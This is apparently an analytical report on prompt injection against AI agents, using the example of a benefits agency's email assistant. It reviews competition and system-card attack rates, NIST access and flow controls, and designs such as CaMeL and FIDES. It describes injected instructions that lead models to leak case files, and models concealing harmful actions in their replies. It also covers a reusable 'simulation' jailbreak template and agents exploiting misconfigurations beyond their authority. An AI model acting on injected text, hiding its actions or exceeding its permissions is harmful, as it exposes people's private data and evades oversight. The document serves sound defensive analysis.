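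The competitors could see the earlier conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause, advantages that real attackers often lack, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the agent. The concealment rule, however, lowers the rates. The more robust models, such as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases but often revealed it in their replies, and those attacks did not count. Such attacks can still do harm. If the benefits assistant sends out a stranger's case file, the file has been disclosed even if the assistant reports it.

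The rates also include the failed drafts people wrote while searching for an attack that worked. Successful attacks were far more reliable when reused. When the team reran them on the same models, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT families. The 44 attacks in the sample that had broken Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from the much weaker Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. With only small changes, one template that told the agent it was inside a simulation worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

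Gray Swan held further rounds of the competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model.

### Results from developers in 2026

Newer models resist injected instructions much better. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, which describes the model's tests and risks, Anthropic reported that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resisting prompt injection. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the card's results on a Gray Swan benchmark. A single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%.

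The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 scenarios of Anthropic's browser tests. Even with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true attack success rate could be up to about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation treats the scenarios as a random sample of what the model will meet, but attackers do not choose at random. OpenAI similarly cautioned in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

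Results also depend heavily on who designs the test. OpenAI added injection figures to its GPT-5.6 card in August. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gave a failure rate of about 0.05% for Sol when OpenAI's automated attacker entered prompts directly in the chat. Indirect attacks succeeded more often, at 3.77% for Sol and 3.32% and 2.94% for the other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna. Anthropic's published benchmark reverses the order, with Luna by far the weakest at a 43.9% attack success rate within fifteen attempts. An agency choosing between these models would reach opposite conclusions from the two documents, both of which come from companies that sell AI models.

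Automated attacks have also improved. OpenAI tested its automated attacker, GPT-Red, in a copy of the Gray Swan competition with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red found a working attack in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human participants. About a year earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found people more effective than automated search. If automated attackers this good become widely available, an attacker will no longer need skill or patience to make hundreds of attempts.

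### The arithmetic of repetition

A low success rate is less reassuring when an attacker can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a success rate of 1%, an attacker who sends 500 emails, which is not a large number for a public mailbox, has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance that all 500 fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Cutting the success rate to 0.2% still leaves the attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 attempts.

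Real attempts are not fully independent, so the success rates developers measure can differ from the formula's predictions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates after one, ten and a hundred attempts on another Gray Swan benchmark. The following table compares these and two of the 2026 results with what the formula predicts from the rate for one attempt.

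| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The formula overestimates every time, probably because it applies one average success rate to scenarios that differ widely. Suppose attacks succeed 2% of the time in half of the scenarios and never in the other half. The average is 1%, from which the formula predicts a 99.3% success rate after 500 attempts. The actual rate would be about 50%, because the attacker would almost certainly succeed in the first half of the scenarios and always fail in the second. CAISI's tests in 2025 fit this pattern. Across five malicious tasks, the average success rate rose from 57% on one attempt to 80% over 25, whereas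 a uniform 57% chance per attempt would have brought it close to 100%.

This is only partly good news for a system's owner, who doesn't know in advance whether the system resembles the scenarios where attacks never succeed or the ones where they succeed quickly. A real attacker can also learn from failures, or start with an attack that has worked elsewhere, so later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first.

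### What filters and training still buy

Filters can still be useful, even though published ones have failed. Anthropic tests its models with and without additional safeguards. For Claude Opus 4.8, whose card appeared in May 2026, VentureBeat reported that the safeguards cut the success rate of attacks from 31.5% to 0.5% in the browser and from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding.

How much safeguards help depends on their quality. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests of Opus 4.5, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards, and 1.4% with its new ones. An organization could truthfully record that it filters its input with either version, so that record alone wouldn't show how well it is protected.

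Safeguards offer less protection when an attacker can keep trying. According to VentureBeat's report on the February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6, a single prompt injection attempt in one setting succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

These results are compatible with the much worse ones from Nasr and colleagues. Anthropic measured how often an attacker succeeds within a limited number of attempts, against safeguards that it maintains and does not publish in full. Nasr and colleagues asked whether a defence would eventually fail against an attacker with ample resources and detailed feedback. Most attackers who email a benefits agency will be closer to the attacker in Anthropic's tests. Nasr and colleagues call detectors limited but still useful, because they are easy to install and block unsophisticated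 attacks.

Training the model is similarly useful, and it protects every application that uses the model. It has improved quickly. On the benchmark with fifteen attempts, The Decoder reported 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for its successor. But the organization deploying the agent usually doesn't control this training, and changing models can undo the benefit. In January 2026, NIST was still asking the public, through CAISI's request for information on agent security, how mature such measures were.

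Filters and training also force attackers to try more often, which gives the organization more chances to notice them.

### Whether a complete fix is possible

Schneier says that preventing prompt injection is "impossible in the general case", but that blocking it in specific cases is getting much easier. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. That concession is stronger evidence than the same statement from a critic, because developers have a commercial interest in claiming a fix.

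The evidence is still too weak to call stopping injected instructions "impossible". The tests show that people keep finding ways past existing defences, and David C's argument about tokens applies to language models as developers build them today. Neither rules out a different kind of model that could resist injection. But testing could not prove that such a model was safe. Nasr and colleagues point out that an evaluation can show only that determined attempts to break a defence failed.

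Better models might still have trouble with injected instructions because people want agents to act on what they read. If a user asks an assistant to deal with whatever a colleague's email requests, the instructions in the email are the task. An agent that ignored every instruction in its data could not do this, so the system needs some way to decide which instructions to follow. That decision depends on who sent the text and what the user meant, and an attacker can lie about both. Designs that enforce rules outside the model don't rely on the model for this decision, but they limit what the agent can do.

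In June 2026, Willison said he would not recommend a production system in which an injection could cause irreversible damage, even though attacks now rarely succeed. He discussed an assistant that had withstood 6,000 attempts, and he accepted that the training developers give their models appeared to make attacks much harder. But he argued that 6,000 failed attempts offer no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The benefits assistant could cause irreversible damage, because the agency cannot take back a case file once the assistant has sent it to a stranger.

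## How far can access controls limit a hijacked agent?

Access controls can greatly reduce what a hijacked agent can reach, but they can't stop it from misusing the access its task requires. Unlike input checks, they don't depend on recognizing the attack. The organization assumes that injected instructions will sometimes get through, so it blocks requests from the model that go beyond the current task. For the benefits agency's email assistant, this could cut the number of files an attacker could reach from 40,000 to 12.

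NIST wrote a good deal about access for agents during 2026, but mostly outside the overlay project and without setting requirements.

### What AC-3 and AC-6 require

AC-3, access enforcement, requires a system to enforce the access the organization has approved. AC-6, least privilege, requires the organization to allow only the access that users, and programs acting for them, need for their assigned tasks. An agency could satisfy AC-3 with an assistant that is allowed to open all 40,000 files, as long as the case system refuses everything else. An assessor who objected would have to do so under AC-6, by asking why a program answering one claimant needs everyone's files.

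The agency could reasonably answer that any claimant may write in, so over a month the assistant may need any file. If its "task" is answering all the mail, access to all 40,000 files is the minimum it needs. AC-6 protects much more against prompt injection if the task is answering a single email. The control's wording allows both readings. Organizations often grant human staff access by job and rely on training and discipline to prevent misuse, but they have much less reason to do the same for an agent that may follow a stranger's instructions.

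Neither base control has a parameter, so NIST can't tighten either one by filling in a blank, the way it did with RA-5. To add a binding requirement, NIST would have to change the control language or select other controls that have parameters.

### The outline's entry for AC-6

In the January outline for predictive AI, NIST listed AC-3 only as a candidate but wrote a full entry for AC-6. The added discussion applies least privilege to people and to "non-human identities", and gives AI agents as an example. NIST advises organizations to consider giving each training pipeline, inference service (the software that runs the model) and monitoring agent its own identity. The discussion also covers restricting service accounts (accounts used by programs) to specific datasets, model files and computing resources.

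The entry's stated purpose is to make the model available only to authorized people. This fits the poisoning attacks it cites, but with prompt injection the agency has to protect its files from a model that an outsider may be steering. The attacker needs no access to the model except an email address. The advice on minimum rights still applies, but an agent overlay would need to explain it as a way to protect files from the model.

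In this entry, NIST also expects the permissions of people, and of programs acting for them, to change over the system's life. For a predictive model, that might mean removing the developers' access when training ends, but the access an agent needs can change from one email to the next.

### What an agent version would specify

The table below separates what NIST has written about access for agents from what an overlay could require. The last column is inference. It lists controls in the existing catalogue that NIST could adapt, but NIST has not said it will use any of them for agents.

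| Specification for an agent | What NIST has written | Inferred: a control that could require it |
|---|---|---|
| A separate identity | Advice in the AC-6 entry and in a blog post of August 2026 | IA-9, which requires unique identities for the services an organization names |
| Access limited to the task and the user served | Advice in the August post; a question in a concept paper of February 2026 | AC-6(8), which stops named software from running with more privilege than its user |
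| Short-lived credentials | Advice in the August post | IA-5, which has a blank for how often to refresh credentials |
| A permission for each tool | A question about agents that gain new tools, in the concept paper | CM-7, which restricts the functions an organization names |
| Human approval for consequential actions | Questions in the concept paper; a warning about overuse in the August post | AC-3(2), which requires two people to approve named actions |

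Some of these controls would need changes. AC-6(8) depends on the software's user having a defined level of privilege, but a member of the public who emails the benefits agency has no account there. AC-3(2) requires two approvers, and an agency might want only one. The predictive outline also lists no controls from the Identification and Authentication (IA) family. NIST may have relied on the baseline for those controls, but the moderate baseline does not include IA-9.

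### Identities and credentials

NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, argues that organizations rushing to deploy agents are repeating old mistakes. One is letting an agent use an employee's login. The agent can then do everything the employee can, and the log shows the employee's name whether the employee or the agent acted. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the person or system operating it.

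An agent shouldn't receive all of that person's access, though. FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI*, an opinion piece, gives the example of a purchasing specialist who can open several document stores. An agent summarizing the documents in one store may need only read access to a particular dataset. In set notation, the agent's access at any moment should be

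*A* ∩ *U* ∩ *T*

where *A* is what the organization ever allows the agent to do, *U* is what the person it serves may do, and *T* is what the current task needs. The agent gets only what appears in all three sets. Checking *U* is the usual remedy for a confused deputy. Adding *T* protects the user from an agent that someone else has hijacked.

Credentials enforce these limits. Many agents use an API key, a fixed string that gives a program access to a service. NIST points out that such a key doesn't prove who is using it and usually gives access to the whole service. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for delegating access, replaces the key with a token that can have specific permissions and an expiry time. Extensions to OAuth can define permissions in finer detail, or tie a token to its rightful holder so that a thief can't use it.

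The August 2025 attack on Drift, a sales chat agent, shows why the breadth and lifetime of an agent's credentials matter. In *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*, Kovalsky, whose employer sells security products, describes how attackers stole Drift's OAuth tokens and used them to take data from more than 700 organizations. The tokens gave broad access that Drift's owners and customers rarely reviewed. The attack was a theft of credentials, not a prompt injection, but in both kinds of attack the damage depends on what the agent's credentials can access.

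Short token lifetimes help much less against prompt injection than against token theft. A token that expires after ten minutes is almost useless to someone who finds it in a log the next day. But a hijacked assistant uses its own valid token within seconds of reading the malicious email, and ten minutes is plenty of time to copy every file the token covers.

### The NCCoE project and its ten tenets

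NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example security systems with commercial products, is working on identity and access for agents. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed the project in February in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked the public how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, how to handle an agent acting on someone's behalf, and how to tie its actions to a human approval. They also asked which controls prevent prompt injection and which limit the damage afterwards.

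Booth and colleagues asked how to judge the sensitivity of an answer that an agent produces by combining several pieces of information, and whether the user may have it. File permissions alone don't solve this problem, because a user may be entitled to see each piece separately but not the combined answer. For example, a caseworker might be allowed to see payment totals by district and a list of claimants' addresses, but combining them could reveal who receives a disability payment.

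The project focuses on agents inside organizations and leaves outside agents from untrusted sources for later. It also excludes systems that only retrieve text and add it to a prompt, which the overlay project covers in its generative AI use case. The benefits assistant would be in scope because the agency controls it, but it serves people outside the agency, whereas the agents in the February paper's office-work example act on prompts from staff.

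The paper drew more than 600 responses, which helped shape ten design tenets. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), published on NIST's cybersecurity blog on October 27, sets them out. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the tenets treat each agent as an accountable identity that an organization can trace to whoever launched it. Under the tenets, an agent's access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved when the stakes rise. The agent's actions should be logged in a record it can't alter.

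The tenets also separate what an agent may do from what it tries to do. In the benefits assistant, the model writes a request, such as one to open file 31,207. A different program holds the agency's access policy, compares the request with the assistant's credential, and allows or refuses it. The decision is deterministic, so the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. An email claiming that a supervisor has authorized the search might lead the model to make the request, but the program never reads the email. To change the program's answer, the attacker would have to change the policy, the credential or some fact that the policy relies on.

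The alternative is to put the rule in the prompt, for example by telling the model to open only the files of the claimant who wrote in. The model would usually comply, but an injected instruction could override the rule. This is why NIST, as quoted by Biometric Update, says that "guardrails alone are insufficient". Guardrails here are safeguards meant to control the model's behavior, such as its training, its instructions and the filters around it. The test results for models and filters support this. In NIST's view, defeating a confused deputy takes a combination of delegation, least privilege, separate policies and deterministic decisions.

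NIST concedes that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. The project's final product will be a practice guide with working examples. NCCoE was still collecting comments on a rolling basis as of its latest project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The tenets aren't controls, so an assessor would have no reason to test an agency's system against them unless the agency or an overlay adopted them.

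### From 40,000 files to 12

Suppose that the claimant asking about a late payment has 12 files. The agency could change its assistant to work as follows:

1. The claimant signs in to the agency's website and sends the question from there, so the website knows who is asking.
2. The website passes the claimant's identity to a credential service. The model has no part in this step.
3. The service issues a credential that can read that claimant's 12 files and expires after ten minutes.
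4. The model reads the question and requests files. The case system checks each request against the credential.
5. The assistant replies. The agency then revokes the credential and clears the session, so the next question starts without any of these files in the model's text.

If the question contains an instruction to collect other claimants' files, the model may still follow it, but the case system denies each request. The injection can reach 12 of the 40,000 files, or 0.03%.

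The percentage understates the improvement, because the harm an attacker can do depends on whose case their text enters. An attacker who signs in as a claimant can reach only their own files, most of which they could probably have requested anyway. An attacker who isn't a claimant can't start a session. The remaining danger comes from text an attacker gets into someone else's case. A landlord's letter or an employer's statement could contain hidden instructions, and the assistant would read them while holding a credential for the victim's files.

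The limit also reduces what an attacker can gain from repeated attempts. If an attacker plants instructions in 500 different claimants' cases and 1% of them work, the attacker can expect about five successes. At 12 files each, those expose at most 60 files. Without the limit, a single success exposes all 40,000. With it, the attacker would have to succeed in about 3,333 separate cases to reach every file.

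All this depends on the website identifying the claimant correctly. If the agency kept its public mailbox and took the claimant's identity from the sender's address or a case number in the message, an attacker could forge the address or type in another person's number. The credential service would then issue a valid credential for the wrong 12 files. An ordinary question about the case might be enough to get information from them without prompt injection.

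The last step in the list is needed because access controls apply when the assistant opens a file, not when it later uses what it read. If the assistant still has the previous claimant's files in its context when a malicious message arrives, it can disclose them without making a request that the case system could refuse.

### What the task's permissions still allow

The assistant needs to read the claimant's files and send messages to do its job, so an injection can misuse both permissions. It could make the assistant send a stranger all 12 files, which might include medical evidence and bank statements. It could also make the assistant tell the claimant, falsely, that the deadline for an appeal has passed. The access policy would allow every step of both attacks. Rules on where the assistant may send information could block the disclosure to a stranger, but not the false message to the claimant.

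A reader objected in a comment on NIST's August post: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." That is correct, and it is a reason to give each tool a separate permission. If the agency adds its tool for changing bank details, the assistant won't need it to explain a late payment. Withholding that permission would keep an injection in that conversation from redirecting the claimant's money. But when a claimant asks to change their bank details, the assistant needs the tool, and an injected account number could replace the real one.

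Misuse of valid permissions is also hard to spot. *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which six national cybersecurity agencies published in May 2026, describes an agent with excessive privileges that acts under a trusted identity. As quoted in Zuplo's *What Regulators Now Expect From AI Agents*, the system then "produces audit logs that appear legitimate and delay detection".

In its comments to NIST, the identity company SpruceID compared prompt injection with attempts to fool a face scanner with a false face. Designers of biometric systems expect such attempts and use some layers of protection to detect them and others to limit their effects. Access controls for agents belong to the layers that limit effects. The comparison is less helpful for measuring how well these controls work, because testers can present a scanner with a standard set of false faces, while the harm from a hijacked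 agent depends on the permissions its owner has chosen.

### When an agent's needs can't be known in advance

Least privilege requires someone to specify what access a task needs. Booth and colleagues asked how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". Organizations use agents partly because nobody has to plan each step. An agent that investigates a software fault might need to read one log file or fifty, and the number may not be clear until it has started. If its owner allows too little access, the agent fails at its work, and the owner will be tempted to allow everything.

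The agency could grant permissions for each task and withdraw them afterwards. It can't predict next month's emails, but it can predict that any question about a late payment will concern one claimant's files, so it can set limits without knowing the agent's exact steps. The limits only have to be narrow enough to contain the damage and wide enough for ordinary work, and restricting access to a single customer, case or project often achieves both.

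Limiting access to one claimant works less well for an agent whose task requires reading across many claimants' files, such as one that looks for fraud in all 40,000. The agency could instead remove that agent's ability to send messages. If hijacked, the agent could still read the files but would have no direct way to pass them on.

Granting access in the middle of a task is riskier. If the assistant can ask for more files when it finds that it needs them, an injected instruction can make it ask and give a plausible reason. The decision has to depend on facts that the attacker can't create or change, such as a recorded family link between two cases, instead of the model's explanation. If there is no such fact, the program can refuse the request or ask a person.

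Permissions also tend to grow after an official has approved them. Kovalsky calls this "authority drift" and gives three causes: an agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, a developer adds a tool to solve an immediate problem, or someone chooses broad access because it is quicker to set up. AC-6(7), which is in the moderate baseline, requires organizations to review users' privileges at an interval they choose and remove those that are no longer needed. An agent overlay could extend that review to agents and also require it whenever an agent gains a tool.

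Few organizations may be ready to use these controls. Zuplo cites a Kiteworks survey in which 63% of organizations could not enforce limits on what agents use their access for. Both companies have products to sell, so the figure is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

Limiting an agent's permissions also fails if the agent can find broader access elsewhere. NIST warns that agents may find forgotten credentials or exploit vulnerabilities to gain privileges, even when their authorization is strictly limited. In October 2026, NIST and two other federal agencies advised organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents to use least privilege and to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. That advice mainly concerns agents that exceed their instructions unprompted. A hijacked agent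 with the same abilities could exploit these weaknesses for an attacker, so the agency would have to remove old passwords from its case notes and configuration files as well as limit its assistant's token.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

Another way to deal with unpredictability is to have a person approve important actions. This can stop an injected action that every access rule would allow. For example, a caseworker might notice that the assistant is about to send medical records to an unfamiliar address.

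NIST supports human involvement but warns of "consent fatigue", in which people who receive too many requests start approving them without reading. Its evidence is an analogy with login approvals, where attackers who have stolen a password sometimes send the owner repeated phone prompts until the owner taps "approve". NIST gives no measurements of how often people wrongly approve an agent's requests. The analogy is also inexact, because an agent's prompts are mostly legitimate, so the user learns from experience that approving them is safe rather than being worn down by a burst of unwanted prompts.

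This could happen at the benefits agency. If, to use invented numbers, the assistant drafts 300 replies a day and a caseworker spends 30 seconds checking each, the checking takes two and a half hours a day. If one draft in 3,000 results from an injection, the caseworker will see one about every ten working days, after approving thousands of harmless drafts. The agency would be paying for much of the labor the assistant was supposed to save and might still miss the attack.

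The agency could ask for approval less often, for instance only when a reply contains an attachment or goes to an address that isn't on file. The software around the model should apply that rule, because an injected instruction could tell the model that no approval is necessary. Gray Swan's competition showed that an injection can also make a model conceal what it is doing, so the approval screen should show the actual recipient and files from the tool request instead of the model's description of them.

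Requests for human input can create a new weakness. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets an agent's tools ask the user for more information during a task. NIST warns that these requests could be used to ask for a password, which would let the agent impersonate the user. For example, injected instructions in an email might lead the assistant to ask a caseworker to "confirm" their login. The protocol's documentation warns against using the feature for sensitive information.

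NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one way to reduce the number of approval prompts. A person approves a series of actions in advance, and the agent then works within that plan. The benefits agency could approve one plan for all routine questions, under which the agent reads a claimant's files and then replies to that claimant. If software outside the model enforced the plan, an injected instruction to add a second recipient would lead to a refusal or a new request for approval. An injection that only changed the wording of the reply would stay within the plan, and nobody would see the reply before the claimant did.

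## How far can flow and boundary controls contain the damage?

Flow and boundary controls can keep an agency's files from leaving even after an injected instruction has taken over the model, provided that ordinary software enforces the rules and someone has labelled the data correctly. They do much less to limit what an agent writes to people it is allowed to contact. If the benefits agency's assistant could reply only to the claimant's address on file, it could no longer send a stranger the 12 files it can open, but it could still send the claimant a false reply.

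Like access controls, such rules don't depend on recognizing an attack. Researchers have built agents on this principle, though most of those agents complete noticeably fewer tasks. NIST's catalogue contains controls that could require something similar, but NIST has not adapted them for agents.

### Controls on where information may go

Access controls determine who may open a file, and AC-4 governs where its contents may go afterwards. The examples in AC-4's discussion text, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, involve network traffic. One is blocking outside traffic that is labeled as coming from inside.

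The enhancement AC-4(1) is closer to what an agent needs. With it, the system bases its decisions on attributes (in practice, labels) attached to the information, its source and its destination, according to G5 Cyber Security's *NIST SP 800-53*. Most of the other enhancements would help less. Enhancements 3 to 32 mainly serve transfers between security domains, and ordinary commercial products generally lack those capabilities, according to the discussion text on Open Security Architecture.

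SC-7, boundary protection, requires a system to monitor and control communication at its outer edge and at important points inside. SC-7(5) requires the system to deny network traffic by default and allow only exceptions the organization approves. SC-7(10) requires the organization to prevent exfiltration (the unauthorized removal of information) and to test for it. SI-15, output filtering, requires checking that the output of named programs matches the expected content.

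These controls would miss most of what a hijacked assistant does if they applied only to network connections. The assistant could email stolen files through the agency's own mail server, and even a firewall that blocks every unapproved connection would let them through. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* describes September 2026 guidance from specialists at the SANS Institute and Amazon's cloud business that applies denial by default to tool calls. A policy engine outside the model checks each call and refuses it unless a rule allows it. The specialists call this the most critical design pattern for agent security.

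The last column of this table is inference, since NIST has written no agent version of any of these controls.

| Control | In the moderate baseline? | What an agent version would have to specify |
|---|---|---|
| AC-4, with AC-4(1) | AC-4 only | Labels for the origin and permitted readers of emails, files and tool results, and rules for combining them |
| SC-7, with SC-7(5) | Both | The tools an agent may call, and the recipients, websites and systems that each tool may reach |
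| SC-7(10) | No | The records that must not leave, and how often to test the agent with injected instructions |
| SI-15 | No | What a normal reply contains, for example links only to the agency's own website |

An overlay would also have to settle which tool calls count as flows. Sending an email obviously does, but a web search also sends its search terms to another company. If the assistant searched the web for a claimant's name and illness, it would disclose both without sending a message. Calendar invitations and comments on shared documents can also carry information out.

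NIST's January outline for predictive AI gives little help here. It omits AC-4 and SC-7(5). It includes a worked entry for SC-7(10), but the entry is about leaks of the model's algorithms, data structures and training data through use of the application. NIST recommends testing whether an attacker can plant data in the model that later helps to extract more of the training set. An organization could follow this advice and still have an agent email a case file to a stranger, because that leak reveals nothing about the model or its training data.

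The list of further candidates includes SI-15 and PT-3(1), but NIST hasn't tailored either. PT-3(1) has organizations tag personal information with the purposes for which they may process it. An agent overlay could build on these tags, but it would also need labels for who may read each item and where it came from.

### The rule against combining three capabilities

Looking at what the agent can do as a whole is simpler than labelling every piece of data. Willison calls the combination of reading private data, processing untrusted content and communicating externally the "lethal trifecta". McKerchar explains in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, a post for the security company Sophos, that an agent with all three capabilities is exposed to data theft through indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs a way to get instructions in, something to steal and a way to get it out, so removing any one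 of them prevents the theft.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on October 31, turns this into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session:

- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

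The "change state" property extends the rule to harms that involve no disclosure, such as deleting records. If a request needs all three properties, Meta wants human approval or another reliable check on the agent's actions. Meta's example, an email assistant much like the agency's, has all three.

| Property to remove | Meta's email assistant | The benefits agency's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | Reads email only from trusted senders | Stops reading email from the public, which is its job |
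| Private data | Has no access to sensitive data or systems | Answers general questions, but can't explain a late payment |
| External communication | Writes only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | Replies only to the address on file, or after a caseworker has checked the draft |

An assessor could apply this rule with little more than a list of the agent's tools and data sources. The rule also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, Meta describes an agent that browses the internet, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

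Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and warns that a design that follows it can still fail, for instance if a user blindly confirms a warning. The rule also doesn't cover what Meta considers less serious results of prompt injection, such as misinformation in the agent's response, though misinformation about an appeal could be serious for a benefits agency.

The rule also doesn't distinguish between registered recipients. An attacker may be a claimant too, with a genuine address on file. If the assistant could still open all 40,000 files, an injection could make it send someone else's file to the attacker's address, and a rule that only checked whether the address was registered would allow this. The system has to check whether that recipient may receive that file, which requires labels unless the assistant's credential already limits it to one claimant.

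### CaMeL: planning before reading

Researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published a design called CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, in 2025. It uses two language models, an idea Willison had proposed in 2023, and adds labels that follow each value through the task. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, describes how the parts fit together. At the benefits agency, they would work like this:

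1. A planning model reads a trusted request, such as "answer this claimant's question from their files", and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program lists the steps and shows which results feed into which tools. The planning model has not seen the claimant's files.
2. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the files and tags each value with information about where it came from and who may have it.
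3. When the program needs a model to read untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. This model drafts the reply, and the interpreter stores the draft as a tagged variable.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy check on the tags. If the policy doesn't allow the draft to go to that recipient, the interpreter refuses to send it.

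If a landlord's letter in the file contains an instruction to forward everything to an outside address, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can only write something odd into the draft. It can't call a tool, and the planning model never reads the draft. The injection can therefore change the value of a variable but can't add a step to the program.

The design depends on the person making the request being trustworthy. That is a reasonable assumption when an employee uses an office assistant, but with a public mailbox the sender may be the attacker. The agency would have to write the trusted request itself, as in step 1, and treat the whole email as untrusted data.

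Planning first stops many attacks without any policy check. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the banking tasks in AgentDojo, the test framework that CAISI also used. They paired each of 16 user tasks with nine injections, and in 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needed a tool that a plan for the user's task would never call. For instance, a plan for summarizing recent transactions has no step for sending money.

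In the other 47 pairs, the plan already contained the tools the attacker needed. The benefits assistant would often have this problem, because all its plans end with sending a message. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL with its policy checks off, 138 of 141 such attacks succeeded with one of the models they used. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the share of tasks it completed fell by half. Garby and colleagues have a competing design, so they had some interest in faulting CaMeL, although their results also confirm that its checks work.

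The rerun revealed one way to bypass the plan itself. A user task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that could run any tool the file named. The program had no fixed sequence of steps to protect, and without policy checks, two attacks succeeded.

Garby and colleagues also found that CaMeL's labels can miss information that leaks through a program's logic. Suppose a program sets a public variable to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a claimant receives no disability payment. If the claimant does receive one, the change never runs, so the variable doesn't get the confidential label and the program may send out the "yes". The loop that reruns a program after a refusal can also leak a secret, because each attempt can reveal one bit through whether the policy refuses it, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker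 would need the planning model to write suitable code, which should be difficult if that model never reads the attacker's text.

### FIDES: labelling data and checking each call

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose its next step as it works, like an ordinary agent. FIDES gives each piece of data an integrity label, which marks it as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

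Anything the agent derives from several sources gets a combined label. One untrusted source makes the result untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read the result. For example, suppose the claimant, caseworkers and auditors may read a bank statement, while only caseworkers and auditors may read a fraud investigator's note. A summary of both documents has the readers

{claimant, caseworkers, auditors} ∩ {caseworkers, auditors} = {caseworkers, auditors}

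so the assistant can't send the summary to the claimant.

Before each tool call, software outside the model checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules:

- **Trusted action.** The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted data has not influenced the decision to take it. A strict version applies the same test to everything the agent passes to the tool.
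- **Permitted flow.** The agent may send information only if *R* ⊆ *S*, where *R* is the set of people who will receive it and *S* is the set of people who may read it.

The permitted-flow rule limits where information can go after an injection, though it doesn't stop the injection from influencing the agent. It would block the transfer if the attacker tried to have another claimant's file sent to his own registered address, because he isn't one of that file's permitted readers.

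The trusted-action rule would leave an ordinary agent able to do very little, because once the model read one email from the public, everything it did afterwards would count as influenced by untrusted data. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the planning model. When a tool returns an email, the software stores the body in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass that name to another tool, or have a quarantined model summarize the contents into a new variable. The planning model can also read the text directly, but from then on the policy restricts what it may do.

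Some tasks depend on what the text contains. For example, the assistant may need to know whether a letter disputes an overpayment before deciding what to do next. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering "yes" or "no", and a policy can let the planning model act on the answer. An attacker may still be able to make the answer wrong, but can't use it to send the planning model a new instruction.

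### What the guarantees cover and what they cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES when neither had policy checks. With the checks, no injections succeeded against either, so hiding text in variables, as FIDES does, mainly helps the agent keep working under the checks.

The FIDES tests used a fixed attack, which would normally be weak evidence of protection against an attacker who adapts. But FIDES does not have to recognize the attack, because if the labels and policies are right, it blocks a forbidden call regardless of what led the model to request it.

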